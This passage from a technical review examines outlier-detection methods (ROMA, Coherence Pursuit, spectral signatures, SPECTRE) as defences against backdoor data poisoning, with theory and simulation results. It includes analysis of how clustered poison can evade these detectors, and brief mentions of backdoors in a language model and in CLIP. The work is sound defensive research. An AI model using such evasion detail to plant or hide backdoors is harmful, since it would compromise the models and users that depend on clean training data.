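| 0.1 | 900 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 55 |

In the last case, a theorem by Menon and Kalyani shows only that the probability of keeping all 100 clean columns is below 87%. The direct calculation gives a probability close to zero.

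The first row is encouraging for a defender who has to test every class, because ROMA would remove almost nothing from a clean class that fitted this model, whereas Tran and colleagues' method deletes a fixed number of examples. If r were close to D, however, clean columns would be as isolated as random ones, and ROMA would flag nearly all of them.

### The April threshold

Menon and Kalyani first published ROMA in April 2018 with a different threshold, and replaced it in September with the one derived above. The earlier paper, Menon and Kalyani (2018), *Fast, Parameter free Outlier Identification for Robust PCA*, uses

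ζ = [4√π · Γ((D+1)/2) · log(1/(1−α/2)) / (N² · Γ(D/2))]^(1/(D−1)),

where Γ is the gamma function and α = 0.05 is the tolerated probability of missing an outlier.

This formula comes from a result by Cai and colleagues on the smallest angle among N random directions. The result applies when N grows and the dimension D stays fixed, so that the directions crowd together and the smallest angle shrinks towards zero. In high-dimensional data, however, even the closest pair may be nearly perpendicular. Cai and colleagues found that the fixed-dimension result already fitted poorly in a simulation with 50 points in 30 dimensions.

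The mismatch makes the April threshold too low. At realistic sizes, the quantity in square brackets is less than 1, so ζ stays below 1 radian (57.3°) however large D becomes. The scores of random outliers, however, approach 90° as D grows. The September threshold rises with these scores and uses a smaller tolerated failure probability than the April version's 5%.

The April paper also gives a simpler condition for separating clean columns from outliers, r < 2 + 2(D−2)/(9π), which allows r up to 23 for D = 300. This is higher than the September limit of 7.9, but the condition only requires the average clean score to be three standard deviations below 90°. The actual threshold is much lower, so meeting the condition does not ensure that the test will not flag a clean column as an outlier.

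### Other thresholds that need neither γ nor r

Heckel and Bölcskei had proposed nearly the same test five years earlier. They flag a column of length 1 if its largest absolute inner product with any other column is below

√(6 log N)/√D.

This is again a limit on the smallest angle, and the proof also uses two union bounds, but the bound for a single pair differs. Heckel and Bölcskei use a general exponential bound. At D = 100 and N = 1,000, this bound is about 16 times the normal tail probability at the same point, so they need a more conservative cut-off.

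The table compares the three thresholds. The last column gives the largest r at which each threshold would wrongly flag less than 1% of 200 clean columns, calculated for noise-free data with D = 300 and N = 400.

| Threshold | Angle for D = 100, N = 1,000 | Angle for D = 300, N = 400 | Largest r with under 1% of clean columns lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMA, April 2018 | 50.0° | 55.2° | 14 |
| Heckel and Bölcskei | 49.9° | 69.7° | 42 |
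| ROMA, September 2018 | 54.6° | 71.2° | 48 |

A difference of a few degrees in the threshold can greatly change how many clean columns are wrongly flagged. With D = 100, r = 20 and 900 clean columns among 1,000, Heckel and Bölcskei's threshold would wrongly flag about 206 clean columns, compared with 4 for the September version of ROMA.

Unlike Menon and Kalyani, Heckel and Bölcskei prove that their test flags no clean columns if r/D ≤ 1/(6 log N), with probability very close to 1 once there are about a hundred clean columns. The guarantee also applies to ROMA because, at any realistic data size, ROMA's threshold angle is larger than theirs, so ROMA keeps every column that their test keeps. For D = 300 and N = 400, the condition allows r up to 8, slightly above Menon and Kalyani's limit of 7.9. It guarantees that all the clean columns survive, while Menon and Kalyani's condition guarantees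 that a sizable share do.

For noisy data, Heckel and Bölcskei multiply their cut-off by 2.3 because their noisy columns vary in length and some may be unusually long. At D = 100 and N = 1,000, this raises the cut-off to 1.48. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the test would flag practically every column. ROMA avoids this factor by rescaling the columns after the noise is added.

Their analysis also covers clean data that lie in several subspaces. A clean column needs only one close neighbour to pass, and that neighbour can come from its own subspace. *Subspace Clustering via Thresholding and Spectral Clustering* (Heckel and Bölcskei, 2013) reports a simulation with 25 clean points in each of many random 5-dimensional subspaces and an equal number of random outliers. The test misclassified 1.7% of points in 50 dimensions, 0.015% in 100 and 0.0025% in 200. The guarantee did not apply in any of these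 cases because r/D was too large.

Another approach is to see how easily the other columns can reproduce a given one. Soltanolkotabi and Candés (2012), in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers*, write each column as a weighted sum of the others and choose the weights z with the smallest total absolute value:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Xz = xᵢ and zᵢ = 0.

Here X is the matrix of columns scaled to length 1. In the toy class, the first column is −1 times the third, so its total is 1, while no combination of the clean columns reproduces the bad one. *Provable Self-Representation Based Outlier Detection in a Union of Subspaces* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2017) illustrates that such a sum for a clean column includes only other clean columns, whereas the sum for an outlier includes both clean columns and other outliers.

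Soltanolkotabi and Candès expect a total of at most about √r for a clean column and about √D for an outlier. They flag a column if its total exceeds √D times a factor that depends only on (N−1)/D, so this threshold doesn't require γ or r either. Their analysis covers only noise-free data. The method also requires solving N optimisation problems, each with N unknowns, and Menon and Kalyani point out that the usual solvers have their own settings, such as a stopping criterion.

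### Simulations with unstructured outliers

Menon and Kalyani tested exact recovery on 1,000 columns with D = 100 and r = 10. They added noise with a hundredth of the signal's energy (a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB) and with a tenth (10 dB). The table shows how often ROMA failed to separate the two groups perfectly.

| Outlier fraction γ | Failures at 20 dB | Failures at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 20.2% |
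| 0.55 | 0.1% | 29.8% |
| 0.95 | 89.5% | 99% |

In nearly all the failures, ROMA flagged clean columns as outliers. It missed an outlier in 0.1% of trials at 20 dB and γ = 0.55, and in none under the other five conditions. These rates agree with the guaranteed limit of 1/N.

Exact recovery can fail because of a single clean column out of hundreds, so these failure rates can overstate the harm to a defender. At γ = 0.95, there are only 50 clean columns. The formula for independent angles predicts that, even without noise, ROMA wrongly flags about two of them on average and at least one in nearly nine trials out of ten, which is close to the observed failure rate of 89.5%.

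In a second experiment, Menon and Kalyani compared ROMA with other methods on 1,000 columns with D = 100 and r = 20. After removing the outliers, they estimated the clean subspace and took the base-10 logarithm of the relative error. A value near −14.6 means the estimate is correct up to the computer's rounding error, and a value near 0 means the method failed to recover the subspace.

| Method | Needs γ or r? | Error at γ = 0.1 | Error at γ = 0.5 | Error at γ = 0.9 | Seconds |
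|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Median Subspace | r | −14.58 | −14.58 | −14.59 | 0.80 |
| Geometric Median Subspace | r | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.044 |
| Coherence Pursuit | γ or r | −14.59 | −14.59 | −14.59 | 0.016 |
| Soltanolkotabi and Candés | No | −14.57 | −14.58 | −14.58 | 58.9 |
| Heckel and Bölcskei | No | −14.58 | −14.58 | −12.73 | 0.019 |
| ROMA | No | −14.58 | −14.58 | −14.59 | 0.037 |

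ROMA matched the best methods without the inputs they require, and it was about 1,600 times as fast as the optimisation-based test. Geometric Median Subspace ran with its default settings, so its failure may be weak evidence of how it would perform with tuning.

However, subspace error is a poor measure of how much clean data a defender would lose. At γ = 0.9, ROMA's error is as low as any in the table, yet by the calculation above it discards about 55 of the 100 clean columns. The error stays low because the remaining 45 are enough to determine a 20-dimensional subspace.

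Coherence Pursuit can perform badly when one of its inputs is wrong. In the April paper, Menon and Kalyani had it build the subspace from its 30 highest-scoring columns. When the data had fewer than 30 clean columns, the selection included outliers and the estimate deteriorated sharply, while ROMA's did not.

Another experiment used 1,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, with heavy Gaussian noise added to between 10% and 80% of them. These data fit the model badly, because clean digits do not lie in a very low-dimensional subspace and the noisy ones do not point in uniformly random directions. The April version of ROMA kept all the clean digits, but with 80% outliers, about 7% of the images it kept were noisy, which means it missed roughly 15 of the 800 outliers. When Coherence Pursuit was given an overestimate of the number of clean images, up to 33% of the images it kept were noisy.

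### The cost on large datasets

ROMA computes the inner product of every pair of columns, which takes on the order of N²D operations for N columns of length D. Menon and Kalyani timed it on 1,000 columns, so figures for millions of examples are extrapolations.

With D = 4,096 and a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, comparing each pair of columns once would take about 41 seconds for one million columns. For 400 million columns, the size of LAION-400M, it would take about 76 days. Splitting the data by label into K classes of equal size reduces the total work by a factor of K, and the classes can be processed in parallel.

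The defender can process the matrix in blocks and record only the smallest angle found so far for each column. Storing all the angles for one million columns would take about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The features themselves take up about 16 gigabytes.

A larger N also lowers the threshold, though slowly. Increasing N from 1,000 to one million columns raises C_N from 6.1 to 8.8, which lowers ζ from 54.6° to 38.9° when D = 100. If the number of clean columns grows in proportion, each one has a thousand times as many potential neighbours, which more than makes up for the stricter threshold when r is well below D.

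For datasets too large for a full comparison, the defender could use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds a close column quickly but sometimes misses the closest one. A miss can only make a column's score too high, so the guarantee that ROMA flags every random outlier would still hold, but ROMA would also flag some additional clean columns.

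## What happens when the outliers resemble one another?

ROMA misses two poisoned columns that lie within ζ of each other, and its guarantee covers only outliers that point in random directions. Rahmani and Li (2021), in *Closed-Form, Provable, and Robust PCA via Leverage Statistics and Innovation Search*, call the assumption of randomly scattered outliers unrealistic and note that misclassified data points can all belong to one cluster. Backdoor poison is likely to form a cluster too.

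### Why poisoned examples cluster

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains that a network assigns clean and poisoned images to the target class for different reasons. In a clean image it detects features of that class, but in a poisoned image it detects the trigger along with features of the image's original class. In the paper's plots for handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the last hidden layer's activations for a poisoned class form two distinct clusters.

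Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured how strongly the trigger determines the result. They pasted a small box onto 200 traffic-sign images from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and relabelled them. The trained network assigned the target label to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes, although it had seen the trigger on only one class during training. When they pasted the box onto random images belonging to no class, at least 98.7% received the target label. A cleanly trained network easily separated poisoned images from two different classes, but the two sets partly overlapped in the backdoored network.

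*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a similar pattern in one 7-billion-parameter language model. Inputs with a trigger fell outside the clusters of normal inputs. In the final layer, inputs for a newly planted backdoor clustered with those for an earlier one.

Poisoned columns can escape ROMA even if they are only slightly similar. For 5,250 columns with 4,096 features, ζ is 83.9°, so two columns count as neighbours if their cosine is above 0.107. If each poisoned column is a shared trigger component plus a random remainder, the cosine between two such columns roughly equals the share of their squared length that lies along the trigger direction, so a trigger that supplies 11% of the squared length is enough to hide the poison.

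One way to avoid this is to compare each example with only a few others. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP, a model that matches images to captions and that an attacker can backdoor by poisoning 0.01% of its data. The method draws random batches of 1,024 images and measures each image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. At that poison rate, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only poisoned one in its batch, so it looks isolated. As the poison share within a batch rose, the neighbour distances of poisoned images fell sharply, while those of clean images barely changed.

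Batches would help ROMA less, because the poison is concentrated in one class. If 1% of the class is poisoned, a poisoned image in a batch of 100 has only a 37% chance of being the only one. Smaller batches improve those odds but leave clean columns with fewer neighbours, so ROMA would flag more of them. The defender could instead use the k-th nearest neighbour, but k would have to exceed the number of poisoned images in the batch, which she doesn't know.

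### The second stage

ROMA_N, Menon and Kalyani's two-stage version of the test, reuses ζ and needs no new input. It works as follows.

1. Run ROMA and set aside the columns it flags.
2. For each remaining column, count how many columns make an angle larger than ζ with it.
3. Find the two columns with the smallest angle between them and make one of them the inlier reference. The column at the largest angle to it becomes the outlier reference.
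4. Assign each column to the reference whose count is closer to its own. Ties go to the inlier group.

Suppose a class has 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned columns, all angles within each group are below ζ, and all angles between the groups are above it. Each column's count is then the size of the other group, which is 250 for clean columns and 5,000 for poisoned ones. The two references come from different groups, and step 4 separates the groups exactly. Menon and Kalyani prove that, under these conditions, the separation fails with probability at most 2N₁N₂/(N²(N−1)), where N₁ is the number of clean columns and N₂ the number of outliers. In this example, the bound is less than 0.002%. The groups must differ in size, because otherwise all the counts are equal.

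The proof assumes that the clean subspace has a random orientation, unrelated to the outliers, which makes the angles between groups large. A trained network may not satisfy this assumption, because it has to give poisoned and clean images the same label. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and plotted the features just before its final layer. Triggered images from the other nine classes moved into a compact region near the target class, with less spread than the clean classes. This supports the idea that poison clusters but counts against the assumption that it is nearly perpendicular to clean data. However, the plot shows only two principal components, so the groups could still be far apart in other directions.

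The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes attacks whose poisoned examples merge into the target class's region of feature space, which makes them hard to find with clustering and distance-based defences. If every pair of columns, whether poisoned or clean, were within ζ of each other, all counts would be zero and ROMA_N would put every column in the inlier group.

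### When the groups swap names

Step 3 assumes that the closest pair of columns is clean. If that pair is poisoned, ROMA_N can still separate the groups, but it labels the poisoned columns as inliers and the clean ones as outliers. A defender who relied on these labels would delete 5,000 clean images and retrain on 250 poisoned ones.

Menon and Kalyani suggest using the rank of each group to tell which is which. Rank is uninformative when the features are noisy, since 250 noisy columns have rank 250 even if they all point in nearly the same direction. The defender could instead treat the smaller group as poison. This assumes γ is below one half, which is a much weaker assumption than knowing γ.

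### When the clean columns are spread out

The exact-separation result requires all clean columns to lie within ζ of one another. Columns spread evenly over a subspace do not meet this condition. With r = 20 and 4,096 features, about 35% of clean pairs are farther apart than ζ, so a clean column's count averages about 2,000 instead of 250. Poisoned columns still have a count of 5,000.

For this case, Menon and Kalyani give a condition under which the inlier group should keep a sizable share of the clean columns:

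N₁ − N₂ > 2(N₁ − 1)P,

where P is the probability that two clean columns are farther apart than ζ. In this example, the condition holds for r up to 37. But the argument takes for granted that the two references come from different groups, and they may not. Among 5,000 evenly spread clean columns, some are almost exactly perpendicular to any given clean column, and one of them may become the outlier reference.

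How often this happens depends on how close together the poisoned columns are. For r = 20, the closest clean pair is about 27° apart. If poisoned columns are typically 37° apart, the inlier reference is clean, and a rough calculation suggests that the outlier reference is also clean about two times in three. When both are clean, their counts are near 2,000, the dividing line falls among the clean columns, and all the poison goes into one group with, on average, half the clean data.

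If poisoned columns are only 16° apart, the inlier reference is poisoned and all the clean columns are nearly perpendicular to it. The outlier reference is then clean, and ROMA_N still separates the two groups, but it labels the poisoned columns as inliers and the clean columns as outliers. So when clean data are evenly spread, ROMA_N works reliably only if the poisoned columns are closer together than the closest pair of clean columns.

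### A class with no poison

ROMA_N's result on a clean class depends on how the columns are spread. If all columns are within ζ of one another, every count is zero and the method flags nothing. If the columns are evenly spread, both references are ordinary clean columns with similar counts, and ROMA_N labels about half the class as outliers on average. On CIFAR-10 with one poisoned class, removing the flagged examples could discard about half of each of the nine clean classes.

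Chen and colleagues faced the same problem with their method, Activation Clustering, which uses k-means to divide each class into two clusters whether or not it contains poison. They propose three checks for poison. The defender can see whether one cluster is unusually small, which requires a bound on the poison fraction. She can compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, and compare it with a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Or she can retrain without a suspect cluster and see whether the new network assigns that cluster's images to a different class.

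The silhouette check is fragile. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a score of 0.11 for classifiers trained on clean handwritten digits, which is within the suggested threshold range. With one network design, the check missed more than half of the attacks, even though the clusters separated the poison well. A defender using ROMA_N would need a similar check and would again have to choose a threshold or a bound on γ.

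### Where Coherence Pursuit fails

Coherence Pursuit, which adds up a column's similarities to all the others, can detect a small cluster of outliers. In one test by Rahmani and Atia, it recovered the clean subspace exactly from 400 clean columns and 20 outliers, no matter how tightly the outliers were clustered. But a large enough cluster scores higher than the clean data.

To find the crossover, suppose that N₁ clean columns are spread evenly over r dimensions and that N₂ identical outliers are perpendicular to them. The squared cosines between one clean column and any r perpendicular directions in the subspace add up to 1, so the average squared cosine between two clean columns is 1/r. The squared cosine between two identical outliers is 1. The scores are therefore

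clean column: (N₁ − 1)/r on average
outlier: N₂ − 1

The outliers score higher than the clean columns once N₂ exceeds about N₁/r, which is about 250 for 5,000 clean columns and r = 20. The change is abrupt because clean scores have a standard deviation of only about 5. Nearly all the poison ranks below the clean data with 230 poisoned columns and above it with 270. At 270, a defender who deletes the lowest-scoring columns removes only clean ones.

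At this point, γ also reaches 1/(r+1), where the clean subspace can become ambiguous in the worst case. The outliers are then as concentrated along their one direction as the clean data are along each of theirs.

The crossover shifts if the poison is less uniform or closer to the clean subspace. The table gives approximate values for 5,000 clean columns and r = 20.

| Poisoned columns | Score | Crossover |
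|---|---|---|
| Identical, perpendicular to the clean subspace | Squared cosines | 250 |
| 37° apart, perpendicular to the clean subspace | Squared cosines | 390 |
| Spread over 5 dimensions, perpendicular to the clean subspace | Squared cosines | 1,250 |
| Identical, at 45° to the clean subspace | Squared cosines | 130 |
| Identical, perpendicular to the clean subspace | Absolute cosines | 900 |

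The last row shows that a defender who expects tight clusters should sum absolute cosines, because squaring gives more weight to very similar pairs. The 45° case is a concern if poisoned features move towards the target class, as they do in Granziol's plots.

Rahmani and Li prove a guarantee with the same structure. For outliers spread over r₀ dimensions, Coherence Pursuit succeeds if N₁/r sufficiently exceeds N₂/r₀ plus a term that grows as the outliers' subspace approaches the clean one. To remove that extra term, they score columns by leverage, where a high value indicates an outlier. Identical outliers each have a leverage of 1/N₂, whatever their angle to the clean subspace, while clean columns average r/N₁. The crossover therefore stays at N₂ = N₁/r, even when the poison lies at 45° to the clean subspace. In a simulation with 180 clean columns in 8 dimensions and 40 outliers close to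 their subspace, leverage scores reliably identified clean columns but Coherence Pursuit's scores did not. The defender still has to supply r and, if the data are noisy, must also choose how many singular values to keep.

### Simulations with clustered outliers

Menon and Kalyani tested ROMA_N on 1,000 columns with D = 200 and r = 10. They placed the outliers in a cluster and varied how tight it was. The table gives the logarithm of the subspace error, which is near −14.5 when recovery is exact. It also gives the typical angle between two outliers, calculated from the simulation settings.

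| Columns and angle between outliers | Coherence Pursuit | Fast Median Subspace | Heckel and Bölcskei | ROMA_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 clean, 100 outliers, 16° | −14.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −14.5 |
| 900 clean, 100 outliers, 37° | −14.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −14.5 |
| 900 clean, 100 outliers, 88° | −14.5 | −14.6 | −14.6 | −14.6 |
| 300 clean, 700 outliers, 16° | −0.01 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −14.4 |
| 300 clean, 700 outliers, 37° | −0.01 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −14.4 |
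| 300 clean, 700 outliers, 88° | −14.5 | −0.5 | −14.4 | −14.4 |

Only ROMA_N succeeded every time. Heckel and Bölcskei's test, which resembles ROMA's first stage, failed whenever the outliers were clustered and succeeded when they were nearly perpendicular to one another.

However, these simulations are favourable to ROMA_N because the clean columns are also tightly clustered, at about 8° apart. The closest pair is therefore clean, all other clean columns are close to it, and the outlier reference has to be an outlier. If the clean columns were evenly spread, the 900/100 case would not satisfy Menon and Kalyani's condition, because P would be about 0.78 and the right side would be about 1,400, compared with 800 on the left. The simulations also include no cluster of outliers tighter than the clean data, so they don't test whether such a cluster would make ROMA_N label the outliers as clean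 and the clean columns as outliers.

They also don't test the crossover at N₁/r. With 900 clean columns in 10 dimensions, Coherence Pursuit should fail at about 90 outliers under that rule, yet it succeeded with 100. The clean columns are so similar that their scores are close to 900, not 90. In the 300/700 case, clean columns score about 290, while outliers score about 650 at 16° and 450 at 37°, which explains both failures.

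In another experiment, Menon and Kalyani mixed clustered and randomly scattered outliers. With 400 clean columns and between 100 and 800 outliers, ROMA_N and Coherence Pursuit performed equally well, and the other methods had large errors.

### Tests on images and video

Real images violate another of ROMA's assumptions. Pixel values are never negative, so no two images can be more than 90° apart, and the average angle is smaller than 90°. A threshold set just below 90° would accept many outliers. Menon and Kalyani therefore replace the 90° in the formula with the average angle between all pairs of columns, θ̄:

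ζ = θ̄ − C_N/√(D−2).

All the tests on real data used this adjusted threshold. One test mixed 1,000 images of a single handwritten digit with 200 images of other digits and averaged the results over 10 trials.

| Method | Digit 0: inliers kept | Digit 0: outliers let through | Digit 1: inliers kept | Digit 1: outliers let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Median Subspace | 34.5% | 0.5 | 76.7% | 0.2 |
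| Coherence Pursuit | 38.5% | 0.7 | 68.3% | 23 |
| ROMA_N | 72.3% | 7.8 | 86.5% | 0.6 |

ROMA_N kept the most inliers in both cases, although Menon and Kalyani had tuned the other two methods for digit 0. With digit 0, it still wrongly flagged about 277 of the 1,000 zeros, which would be a serious loss for a defender, and it removed 192 of the 200 other digits. If those 200 had been poison, about 8 would have remained in the training set. The outliers in this test came from nine different digits and shared no trigger, so they probably resembled one another less than backdoor poison would.

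The next test mixed 400 photographs of one kind of vehicle with 100 of another, using airplanes, bikes and cars. ROMA_N scored zero error on all three combinations. Coherence Pursuit failed on one and Fast Median Subspace failed on all three, both with the settings chosen for the digits. But Menon and Kalyani recorded zero error whenever one of the two output groups contained only one kind of vehicle. A method that picked out 10 of 100 cars and left the other 90 among the bikes would also score zero, so ROMA_N's scores do not show that it found all the outliers.

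The video tests are closer to the poisoning problem, because consecutive frames of the same event resemble one another. In a video of a waving tree, ROMA_N, Coherence Pursuit and Fast Median Subspace all found the frames in which a person walks past, but Heckel and Bölcskei's test found none of them. In a second video, of a person in front of a computer screen, ROMA_N and Coherence Pursuit found all the frames with the person, and Fast Median Subspace missed a few.

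Two further videos showed a cyclist on a crowded footpath. In one, ROMA_N and Coherence Pursuit both found every frame with the cyclist, but ROMA_N kept 92 of the 107 ordinary frames, while Coherence Pursuit kept only 40. In the other, ROMA_N found all the cyclist frames, while Coherence Pursuit and Fast Median Subspace found none using settings that had worked on the earlier videos. This is the best evidence that avoiding tuned settings helps when the data change.

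ROMA's guarantee does not cover the adjusted threshold. The adjustment moves the centre of the angles away from 90° but keeps the standard deviation derived for random directions, which may not hold for real images. The average angle depends on how similar the clean columns are and on how many outliers there are. The threshold therefore depends indirectly on γ and r again, although the defender doesn't have to supply them.

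The adjustment can also make detection worse. In the simulation with 900 clean columns and 100 outliers at 16°, most pairs consist of two clean columns about 8° apart, so the average angle is only about 23°. The adjusted threshold would be about −2°, so ROMA_N would flag all 1,000 columns in the first stage. With the original threshold, it separated the same data perfectly. A defender would have to decide which threshold suits her features, and Menon and Kalyani give no rule for choosing.

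## What must existing poison detectors be told, and how well do they work?

Several existing poison detectors run on network features, and they also need information that a defender may lack. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE need an estimate of how much poison there is. Newer methods avoid that estimate but need a tuned threshold or a set of clean examples. Given the right inputs, these detectors catch most of the poison from simple attacks, but on subtler attacks they catch anywhere from almost none to nearly all of it.

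### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues process one class at a time, in three steps.

1. Run PCA on the class's columns and take the first direction, v (the top singular vector).
2. Score each centred column by the square of its projection onto v.
3. Delete the highest-scoring columns, 1.5 times the assumed poison count. After doing this for every class, retrain from scratch.

This method relies on the effect that made ordinary PCA fail in the toy class with three features, where the long bad column pulled the first direction out of the clean plane. That column scores 7.7, while each clean column scores 0.5. The short bad column is too weak to pull the first direction out of the plane. It scores 0 and each clean column scores 1.5, so the method deletes clean columns.

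The same competition decides what happens in a real class. If a share γ of the columns has an average at distance δ from the clean average, the variance along the line joining the two averages grows by γ(1−γ)δ². When this growth is large compared with the existing variance, v turns towards the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/γ,

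where the two μ are the groups' averages and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. (They write ε for γ in this formula.)

With 250 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, 6/γ is 126, so the averages must be at least 11.2σ apart. With 50 poisoned images, they must be at least 24.6σ apart. The columns are separated if some cut-off has less than a fraction γ of the clean columns above it and less than a fraction γ of the poisoned columns below it. With 250 poisoned images, at most 238 clean and 11 poisoned columns can be on the wrong side.

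This result describes whole distributions. The version for a finite dataset replaces 6 with 10, which raises the distance for 250 poisoned images to 14.5σ. It also requires on the order of D·log(N)/γ columns, or roughly 740,000 for 4,096 features. The theorem therefore explains why the method can work but does not cover a CIFAR-10 class.

The method did well in its first tests. Tran and colleagues report results for eight backdoors, each planted once with 250 poisoned images and once with 500. The method removed all the poison in 9 of the 16 runs. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but retraining still cut the backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a cleanly trained network. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into a single class to make the clean data more varied, the method removed all the poison in all eight runs that targeted that class.

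Hayase and colleagues found the detector more fragile. They labelled images of marked trucks as deer and gave the detector the correct number of poisoned images. It removed 471 poisoned images when there were 500, but only 103 when there were 250 and none when there were 125.

### Poison in low-variance directions

These failures can occur even when the poison is far from the clean data. Suppose a class has two features, and the clean columns have a standard deviation of 5 in the first and 1 in the second. The 250 poisoned columns have the same spread, but their average is shifted by 10, or ten standard deviations, along the second feature, so a plot of that feature would show two separate groups.

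The variance is 25 along the first feature and 1 + 0.045 × 100, or about 5.5, along the second. The top direction is therefore the first feature, where clean and poisoned columns look the same. If the defender deletes 375 columns by this score, she removes about 18 poisoned columns and 357 clean ones, which is no better than deleting at random.

SPECTRE avoids this by whitening the data, or rescaling them so that the clean columns have the same variance in every direction. In the example, dividing the first feature by 5 leaves variances of 1 and 5.5, so the top direction now points toward the poison. Hayase and colleagues report that the poison in real features commonly lies in low-variance directions like this one.

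The defender needs the covariance of the clean columns for this, but she doesn't know which columns are clean. If she used the covariance of all the columns, both variances in the example would become 1 and neither direction would stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator that assumes the clean data are Gaussian. The estimator looks for a quadratic function of the columns that varies more than it would on Gaussian data, deletes the columns where the function's values are most extreme, and repeats until it finds no such function.

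An accurate estimate requires on the order of D²/ε² columns, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. For 4,096 features and ε = 5%, that is several billion. SPECTRE reduces this number by first projecting the columns onto their top k principal directions. Even k = 20 would require about 160,000 columns, so SPECTRE also works in practice without meeting the conditions its theory requires.

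The last step is the quantum-entropy score. For a whitened column h, it is

τ = hᵀQh / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened columns, including the poisoned ones. ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. α controls how much weight goes to directions with excess variance. At α = 0, the score is proportional to the column's squared length. As α grows, the score approaches the column's squared projection onto the direction of greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout, which in the example gives the second feature about 55 times the weight of the first.

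The two extremes, scoring by the top direction alone and scoring by squared length, can both fail. In a test with 500 poisoned images and a single trigger, the top direction alone missed 118 of them, because the poison varied along many directions and the top one was 36° away from the line joining the two averages. Squared length missed 3 and α = 4 missed none. With 62 poisoned images and three triggers, squared length missed 22, while α = 4 and the top direction each missed 5.

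The table shows how many poisoned images each detector removed in selected CIFAR-10 tests. Every detector received the correct number of poisoned images and removed 1.5 times that many images. Activation Clustering also had unrealistic help from an oracle that identified which of its two clusters contained more poison.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Backdoor success without defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by Activation Clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
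|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, one trigger | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| Pixel, two triggers | 500 | 98.7% | 172 | 186 | 495 |
| Pixel, three triggers | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Clean-label | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |

In the two-trigger test, the backdoor still worked on 91.4% of triggered images after the spectral-signature clean-up and on 0.0% after SPECTRE. Activation Clustering removed three quarters of the poison in the one-trigger test, but the 125 poisoned images that remained kept the backdoor working on 82.0% of triggered images.

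Robust whitening accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. SPECTRE removed 245 of 250 poisoned images in a test with three triggers. It removed 119 with ordinary whitening and none without whitening.

All these tests used deer as the target class. Hayase and colleagues also tried other pairs of classes, and SPECTRE failed on some of them. With three triggers and 125 poisoned images, it removed at most one poisoned image in three of nine other pairs. When they added triggers to dog images and labelled them as cats, the backdoor worked on 53.3% of triggered images before the clean-up and on 66.8% after it. They suspect that clean and poisoned features merge earlier in the network in these cases. If so, a detector would have to use features from an earlier layer.

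### How SPECTRE chooses k

SPECTRE can automatically choose k, the number of dimensions it projects the data onto. Choosing k is similar to the defender's problem with r, but k serves a different purpose, because the k directions must include the one that separates the poison. If k is too small, the projection may discard that direction. If k is too large, the projection keeps directions in which the clean data are far from Gaussian, and the covariance estimate fails.

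The acceptable range of k depends on the attack. k had to be at most about 55 against 500 clean-label images, but at least about 85 against 31 images with two pixel triggers.

To choose k, SPECTRE runs the whole procedure for each candidate value and deletes the columns it flags as suspect. It then whitens all the columns, including the deleted ones, using the covariance of the columns it kept. It picks the k with the highest average score. If the deleted columns were poison, they no longer distort the covariance, so they look extreme after whitening and raise the average.

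| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Fixed at 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Automatic | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The automatic choice is thus nearly as good as one made with full knowledge of the poison. SPECTRE finds the target class in the same way, by selecting the class with the highest average score. It was right for every attack that worked on more than 33% of triggered images. But it always selects a class, so it would still delete columns from one class in a dataset without poison.

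SPECTRE still needs the poison ratio ε as an input. It uses ε to set how many columns to delete, both in the final step and for each candidate k, and how much excess variance the robust estimator tolerates. Hayase and colleagues found that once the number of deleted columns reached the number of poisoned images, deleting more hardly changed the share of poison removed. This shows that the 1.5 factor doesn't have to be exact. But they varied only the number of deletions, so the test doesn't show what happens when the estimator itself receives the wrong ε.

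### The trial of robust PCA

Hayase and colleagues also tried robust PCA in the projection step, replacing the top k directions of all the columns with an estimate of the top k directions of the clean columns alone. This did not improve performance, though they give no figures.

This result is weak evidence of how well robust PCA works as a detector. Projecting onto the clean subspace discards the part of a poisoned column that column-outlier methods use to detect it, so SPECTRE would have to find the poison from the part that remains in the subspace. The cited robust PCA methods also differ from column-outlier methods because they estimate the principal directions of a distribution from contaminated samples and don't use angles between columns. A fair test would use the distance from the subspace, or the angles between columns, as the score.

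The trial does suggest that contamination of the top k directions was not SPECTRE's main difficulty. Whitening within those directions mattered much more.

### FLARE and density clustering

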